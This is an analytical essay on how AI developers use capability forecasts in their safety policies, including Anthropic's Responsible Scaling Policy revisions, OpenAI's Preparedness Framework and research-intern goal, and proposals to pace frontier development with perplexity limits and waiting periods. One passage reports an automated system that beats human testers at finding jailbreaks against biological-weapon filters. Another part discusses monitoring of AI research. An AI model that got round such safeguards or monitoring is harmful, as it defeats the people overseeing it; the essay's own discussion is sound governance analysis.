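Suppose a company tests its models for a dangerous ability every six months, and the safeguards against that ability take nine months to build. A model that lacks the ability when tested in January might gain it in March. The company would find out in July and finish the safeguards the following April, thirteen months after the danger began. To do better, the company has to predict how much its models could improve between tests, so it can set its warning threshold at least that far below the dangerous level. It also has to predict how long the safeguards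 will take to build.

Anthropic's original policy quantified the first of these predictions using effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of other improvements. The tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model that narrowly passed one test would still be below that level at the next.

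Converting a buffer like this into time requires another forecast, of how fast progress will be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. If progress ran twice as fast, which in the example means 81-fold growth in a year, the same buffer would last less than five months. A company that tested only on a fixed six-month schedule would see threefold growth between tests at the first pace and ninefold at the second, which is more than the buffer allows. The buffer is therefore most likely to fail when progress suddenly accelerates.

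In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. More seriously, staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no technique for predicting it with confidence. They had relied on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It then removed the sixfold requirement from the policy and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's performance. The new wording more accurately reflected what anyone could predict, but outsiders lost a figure they could have used to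 check the company's work.

Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long safeguards take to put in place. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding plan for its next tier of protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which guard against theft of a model and its misuse for weapons. It activated them seven months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Some of the work had begun before the plan appeared, so the whole process took more than seven months, and a five-month buffer would have been too short.

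Google DeepMind uses forecasts to decide when its safety tests should raise an alert. In the first version of its framework, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Since early 2025, the framework has paired "critical capability levels" with early-warning tests. The company sets each test's alert threshold so that a model reaches it if the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company has also added "tracked capability levels" for abilities that are below critical but that it wants to monitor.

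In spring 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, that new versions in the next few months might reach the critical level, and that it had sped up work on safeguards as a result. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, still fell short of the critical level by the company's assessment. Even if one counts the alert as a false alarm, it wasted little effort, because Google DeepMind would probably have needed the safeguards eventually.

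### From promises to plans

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was binding on the company if a model reached a capability threshold. The opening summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

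Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this promise with two lists of measures for each threshold. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The second, more demanding list contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For the most capable models, the second list calls for security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop most operations by the world's leading cyber powers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

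Anthropic's reason for loosening the commitment was that the level of risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its decision therefore rested partly on a forecast of how its competitors would behave.

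The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued for it inside the company for about a year, then defended it in an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee complains that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work, and acknowledges that many people saw the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast" to pause alone, an impression for which the employee accepts Anthropic was responsible. The Federal Reserve's "late 2014" guidance caused similar confusion, and economists described it with the same image from the *Odyssey*. A note in version 2 did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but a reader who relied on Anthropic's own summary had good reason to think the promise was firm.

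The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy leaves Anthropic with "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that a model is safe, and it decides what counts as strong. Mowshowitz still expects the policy to influence the company's choices, but he thinks it rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

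Critics had complained about such changes before. Obsolete's 2025 newsletter report *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had removed a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 standard by the time a model reached ASL-3, and that the main version history did not flag the removal. Anthropic did record the change in the policy's changelog, under March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. But the summary of that version on its website lists the other changes but not this one.

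How much was lost in version 3 depends on how far the old promise would have constrained Anthropic. Its board could always have revised the policy, and a promise to stop is hardest to keep when the time comes to stop, as with the central banks in the earlier discussion of guidance. Still, a company that publicly breaks a clear promise damages its reputation, and version 3 reduces the damage Anthropic would suffer if it chose not to stop. The timing also lends critics some support. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. The internal campaign for the rewrite began well before then, so this difficulty probably didn't cause it. But a company will feel the strongest pressure to loosen a threshold just as its models approach it.

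None of the later versions brought back the commitment to pause. Anthropic clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In November 2026, its chief executive announced a delay to its next training run (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts its public risk reports. It also reduced guaranteed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

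### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. The company describes these as "not hard commitments" but says it will publicly grade its progress toward them. In the roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its AI systems could do everything that large teams of top researchers now do, or enormously speed up those teams, in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then.

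Anthropic ties its commitments to the forecast only loosely. It calls the event plausible without giving a probability, and it expects, but does not promise, to meet the goals.

Anthropic publishes the goals mainly to coordinate its own staff. Many of the goals need people in different departments, who report to different managers, to prioritise the same work. The company hopes that clear public goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes this happen, and believes that the Responsible Scaling Policy did so for the ASL-3 protections. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version. This is a favourable case for using a shared date to coordinate people, because they are colleagues who need to be ready at the same time.

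Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives superseded goals, so readers can compare the original wording and dates with what happened. The table covers the goals that had dates as of May 2026 and those that Anthropic had already completed.

| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29; no new dated goal |
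| Launch long-shot security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Reported complete April 2 |
| Plan and cost an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Reported complete July 8 |
| Prototype a way to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly achieved |
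| Outperform outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |
| Automate the investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make a large set of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open; scope widened |

In October, Anthropic also added goals to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by December 15, 2026, and, by January 15, 2027, to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it hasn't.

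The clearest success was Anthropic's goal for finding ways around safeguards, which it met almost three months early. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It then built an automated system to do the same and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its filters against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal, because it was a research problem.

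On May 5, ten days before its plan for a secure research environment was due, Anthropic moved the target to September 30 so that the people involved could work on broader security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". This timeline seems to have influenced the company's priorities, since a slow project to isolate its networks makes much less sense if powerful AI is eighteen months away than if it is ten years away. Yet by October Anthropic had built a prototype environment and was planning to run some of its systems in isolated environments "in the near future", so the plan seems to have been worth finishing despite the company's doubts in May. Anthropic also admitted that it had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

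The goal that Anthropic retired concerned Claude's constitution, a public document describing how its models should behave. The company reported that it had kept the document up to date and made alignment assessments a regular part of its work. It had also checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped the routine checks. But it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended, although it had apparently stated high confidence in that part of the goal. In July it had also changed the 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution. The 90 days used to start with an internal update to the document, and now they start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on that update. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it lets the public version lag behind the internal one for longer.

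Data retention shows the purpose of the dates most clearly. Anthropic had promised that, within six weeks of finishing its report, it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It announced on time that it would not. It was starting a major project on data retention, but felt that a separate dated goal would not be "helpful as a forcing function" because other internal processes would serve that purpose. That is a reasonable way to treat a date meant to coordinate work, but outsiders who wanted a date to hold the company to got no substitute.

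The changes suggest that the dates do more to make Anthropic explain its progress than to keep the work on schedule. Anthropic publicly accounted for every goal that came due by October no later than nineteen days after its original or revised date. Without the dates, it could have delayed testing its safety arguments without telling anyone. But the company sets the goals, moves them and judges whether it has met them. It has said it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't deliver, and moving the May target to free up staff is consistent with that. Still, outsiders can't easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver, because a project usually falls behind when people are working on something else.

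It is also uncertain how much the 2027 forecast influenced the schedule. All but one of the goals open in May were due by January 1, 2027, just before the forecast date, as we would expect if the forecast had determined the deadlines. But companies often choose year-end deadlines anyway. The forecast was also worded identically in Anthropic's May and October roadmaps, so we have not been able to see whether a later forecast would lead to later deadlines. After Anthropic retired its goal for systematic alignment audits, it still listed them among the things it expected to have in place by early 2027. The largest security goal is due in July 2027, which could easily be after the capability arrives.

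### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the same event that the roadmap forecasts. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research. For the second condition, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can trigger the if-then rule.

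Anthropic found this threshold hard to define. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April the company changed the comparison to the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help, and began to require that further acceleration be likely rather than just possible. Anthropic reasoned that AI might only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, in which case there would be no runaway progress. The distinction is sensible, but it made the threshold harder to meet when the company was close to it.

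Researchers disagree about how close Anthropic is to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the company's documents. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private report, concluded from the published evidence that the company had already crossed it (*AI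 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Anthropic used a forecast to settle the question. In a November 10 filing for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

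The reason to count an expected doubling, and not only an observed one, is the same as the reason for an early-warning margin. Test results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits to observe a doubling will act late. Anthropic disclosed in the same filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Outsiders can't check an expectation whose basis is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts of how future models would perform. In its filing, Anthropic also doesn't specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

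It is unclear what the determination has changed. Under the earlier policy, a company that met a threshold without the required safeguards would have had to stop. Under version 3, meeting this threshold calls for measures that Anthropic was mostly already working on, including the "eyes on everything" monitoring, which was still seven weeks from its target date. The policy also requires external review of heavily redacted reports on models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic has not classed any existing model as crossing it. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

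### OpenAI's two Preparedness Frameworks

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to forecasting how the risks from its models would develop, so that it would have enough lead time for safety and security measures. A dedicated team would make the forecasts and report regularly to an internal safety group. OpenAI would test its models at every doubling of effective compute and rate them as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

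Several rules in OpenAI's framework applied when a model reached a risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it. If OpenAI forecast high risk, it would strengthen its security. If it forecast critical risk, it had to have enough safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level to bring the remaining risk back down to high. If the forecasts are good, this lets a company prepare for a danger before it begins instead of discovering it months later. But the framework had no rule for how confident a forecast had to be, so two careful people with the same evidence could disagree about whether a rule applied.

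Version 2, from April 2025, relies less on forecasting. It has only two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. The language about forecasts remains only for Critical, which also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI reduced the areas it tracks to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, the leading indicator of Critical is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is progress equal to a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This is a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's doubling, and OpenAI would have to observe it rather than forecast it.

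OpenAI kept making forecasts under version 2. In June 2025 it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm and said it was acting as a precaution, so the episode is poor evidence that the forecast was accurate. The forecast was still useful in that the safeguards were ready. The EU's later Code of Practice, unlike version 2, requires companies to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk.

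### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some clauses in these frameworks require a company to forecast what its competitors will do. Anthropic added several when it gave up its commitment to pause. The strongest applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It has also committed to matching its competitors' level of safety, with delays if necessary, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily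 delay.

To judge whether a competitor will "soon" catch up, Anthropic would have to estimate the progress of companies that keep their research secret, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. The default is also not to wait, so Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it thinks it is probably a year ahead but isn't sure. A clause with the opposite default would require a delay unless there was clear evidence that a competitor was close. Poor forecasts would then lead to more caution, but Anthropic might lose its lead to a less careful developer, which is the outcome it rewrote its policy to avoid.

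OpenAI's equivalent clause requires less foresight because its trigger is a release, which anyone can observe. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind states more vaguely that its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers broadly adopt similar ones.

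By contrast, the oldest clause of this type, in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the commitment because it worried that the final stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

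This clause in OpenAI's Charter depends on a forecast more directly than anything else in these documents, because the whole obligation rests on a probability and a date. A chance of just over 50 percent in two years is equivalent to about 29 percent a year, and experts who look at the same evidence about AGI differ by far more than that. OpenAI would also make the forecast and decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, while having the most to lose from a positive answer. The Charter was still on its website in 2025, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. Outsiders can't tell whether no rival has met the condition or OpenAI has never made the estimate.

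## Dated research goals and proposals to slow down together

OpenAI would have to guess at a rival's progress to apply the clause in its Charter, but it knows far more about its own. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028.

Journalists interpreted the dates differently. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, a TechCrunch report from the same day, OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems, which sounds like a forecast. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, an article from about halfway to the first date, called it a promise. OpenAI calls the intern a goal. If September 2026 had passed with no intern, OpenAI could have said it had missed a target, while its critics could have said it had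 broken its word.

### The research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". The company defines a research intern as an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

Many of the measurements show how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that researchers had much more computing power too.

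The evidence on whether the agents succeed is more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge tasks whose outcome could be established, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The definition includes human direction, so people can step in, and it sets no minimum success rate. A system that finished one in five multi-day tasks, with an engineer correcting it twice a day, would count as an intern, and so would one that finished nine in ten without help. OpenAI has probably met its goal under this definition, but the definition made the goal easy to meet. The article from six months earlier had described a more demanding system, one that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries.

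OpenAI published clearer figures on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

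Some of the doubling in the success rate over seven months could come from a change in the mix of tasks. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the average success rate would be 52 percent. If three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, it would be about 66 percent, with no change in the agents' ability. Monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably by August. The success rate could also understate the improvement, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

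The November figures also suggest that "intern" overstates the agents' ability. Two months after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents still failed more than half the time when left alone with half a day's work. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, a 46 percent success rate at three hours implies a rate of about 0.2 percent at 24 hours, or three working days. That estimate is too low if agents catch some of their own mistakes, but it suggests that people still contribute much of what is needed to finish a multi-day task.

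### Why OpenAI's success is hard to score

If an outside forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, anyone can check the forecasts by counting whether about seventy happen. The test is fair because the forecaster doesn't cause the events, define them or decide whether they happened. OpenAI did the work on its "automated research intern" itself and, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained, also wrote the definition and graded the result.

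A lab's forecast about its own work is partly a statement of intent, because the lab controls the work. Someone who predicts in January that they will run a marathon in June, and then trains every day, doesn't show much forecasting skill by finishing. Similarly, OpenAI could have moved people and chips onto the intern project whenever it fell behind.

Companies' control over the definition does more damage. Suppose ten companies each give themselves an 80 percent chance of building an "AI intern" by some date, and four would succeed under a strict definition but eight under a loose one. If the companies settle on the loose definition when the date arrives, their forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. Someone who had read "intern" strictly and planned around an 80 percent chance would have been badly misled, because only four of the ten met that definition.

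Missing the date would have been more informative than meeting it. If a company can choose the definition, assign the staff and judge the result, and still admits that it missed, the work was probably much harder than it expected.

The March 2028 goal has the same problem, though OpenAI still has time to fix it. TechCrunch described the system as "fully automated", while OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Supervision could mean a weekly meeting or constant correction. To make the goal testable, OpenAI would need to say in advance which tasks count, how often the system must succeed, how much help it may have and who will judge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already comes closer to this by using a fivefold speed-up to indicate critical self-improvement.

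The goals can still be useful inside OpenAI, because a research team can organise itself around a vague target, much as Anthropic's staff do around the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The vagueness becomes a problem when outsiders treat OpenAI's success in 2026 as evidence that its 2028 date is reliable.

### Whether the dates move people, chips and money

The best evidence that the goals changed anything concerns OpenAI's own research. The halfway article relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* that the company had refocused its entire research operation on building an AI researcher and was redirecting resources to it. The intern was to run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. The goal therefore seems to have affected what people worked on. Its effect on how many chips OpenAI bought is much less clear, since the company would have wanted many anyway to train and serve its models.

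The evidence linking the dates to investment is mostly their timing. Altman announced them on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. An ambitious schedule is useful to a company looking for investors, but that day was also a natural occasion to describe the company's plans. Nobody has published evidence that the dates led investors to pay more or OpenAI to hire differently. The dates have not changed since October 2025, so outsiders haven't been able to see whether spending would change with them.

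Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is only a few years off. One topic of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, was whether Anthropic buys too little computing power for a company that believes this. But a company can believe a forecast and still buy less than it seems to call for. If it orders chips for 2028 and its customers arrive in 2029, it has to pay for a year of idle chips, which might bankrupt it. A careful company could therefore think 2028 the most likely date and still order for a later one. Spending is thus a poor guide to what a company believes, and vice versa.

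### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Around the time OpenAI declared its intern goal met, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of accelerating progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei published a similar appeal that autumn. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made more specific proposals for **pacing**, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement.

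Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. But he thinks AI is now improving so fast that companies need to slow down to make it safe. He proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers to control the pace of frontier AI development.

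Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself by delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), Amodei explains that Anthropic had raised its standard for security and alignment and needed time to meet it. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

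As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

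OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

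They suggest measuring progress by **perplexity**, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model reads text in fragments and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the fragments that actually come next. If it gives every correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At one quarter, it is 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

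loss = −(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct fragment.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed figures that OpenAI had kept private for years. OpenAI now measures them on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

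| Model or milestone | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The last row is a capability forecast without a date. Pachocki has in effect split an AI timeline into two questions: when pretraining will reach a given loss, and what a model with that loss will be able to do. Engineers can answer part of the first fairly well, because they can predict the loss of a large training run from the losses of much smaller ones. They have much less evidence for answering the second. In 2023, nobody could have inferred from the number 0.76 that models would start solving open problems in mathematics at that loss.

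Even the first question is hard to answer more than one model ahead. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months after GPT-4, had a loss of about 0.904, roughly 0.006 lower than GPT-4's. At that rate, reaching 0.76 would have taken nearly thirty years. OpenAI reached it by November 2026, two and a half years after GPT-4o's release. The thirty-year estimate is very rough because the published figures are rounded, but no plausible unrounded figures would have given two and a half years.

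#### Kaplan's reply

Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. This can make a model much more capable without changing the loss of the original model. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) highlights Kaplan's best example, which compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them the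 same, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Kaplan also worries that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He thinks loss is easy to game, too. For example, a company could leave some of its best code out of pretraining to stay under the limit, then teach the model that code afterwards.

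Companies can't currently compare their figures because each measures loss on its own code. Swapping test files wouldn't solve this, since a company could train on a rival's file. An outside evaluator could hold one secret test for all of them, and Kaplan proposes having evaluators inside the companies.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about 52 percent of the speed of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's improvement would take about 23 months. It could easily slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve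 pretraining would work harder on everything else.

A limit on loss still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could keep improving this way under a cap on computing power, but the improvement would show up as lower loss. Mowshowitz thinks loss is a good candidate for one measure among several, which is probably about right.

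### Which parts need a forecast

Pacing proposals appear to replace arguments about dates with measurements. They do so only in part.

| Measure | What a company can check now | What it has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of six weeks or more | Whether its security and alignment meet its own standard | How dangerous the next model would be if the standard is too low |
| Waiting period before research use | Whether it has a new frontier model, and how many days have passed | How long a wait is needed to make a difference |
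| Limit on perplexity | Whether a model has reached the limit | What models just beyond the limit could do |
| Safeguards required to pass the limit | Whether people can monitor today's models | Whether the same monitoring will work on stronger ones |

In each case the company acts when a measurement reaches a threshold, but somebody needs a forecast to decide where to set the threshold. This is still an improvement, because two companies that disagree by ten years about when AGI will arrive could agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 until monitoring improves. They would only have to agree that models beyond 0.70 might be dangerous, and neither would have to be right about when it will reach that point.

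OpenAI has not proposed a number for the limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but don't say what level it should be set at, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but no company can break the limit until someone gives it a number.

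### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's measures would slow that progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

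| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of the delay's length.

The low figure depends mainly on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep designing better training methods and improving existing models, so the next model starts late but benefits from what they learned in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each time it delays that model's help in building the next one. The estimates for waiting periods are generous, though. The 14-day figures assume Anthropic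 keeps up the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, and the 60–90 day figures assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so a finding that a company's voluntary measures achieve little supports its case for stronger measures.

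OpenAI's experience in August gives the model's main assumption some independent support. After early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power they used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. They used 17 percent more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, though the work on other models may have been less valuable.

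#### What the delay might be worth as a signal

Lifland's estimate covers only the direct effect on capabilities. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its next model's alignment and protection against theft, and whether that is worth losing two or three days depends on how well it uses the six weeks.

The delay might also influence other companies. If it raised the chance of an agreed one-year slowdown by one percentage point, the expected postponement from that alone would be 3.65 days, which is more than the direct effect. Nobody can measure a one-point change in such a chance, so people can assume it or not depending on whether they already favor the delay.

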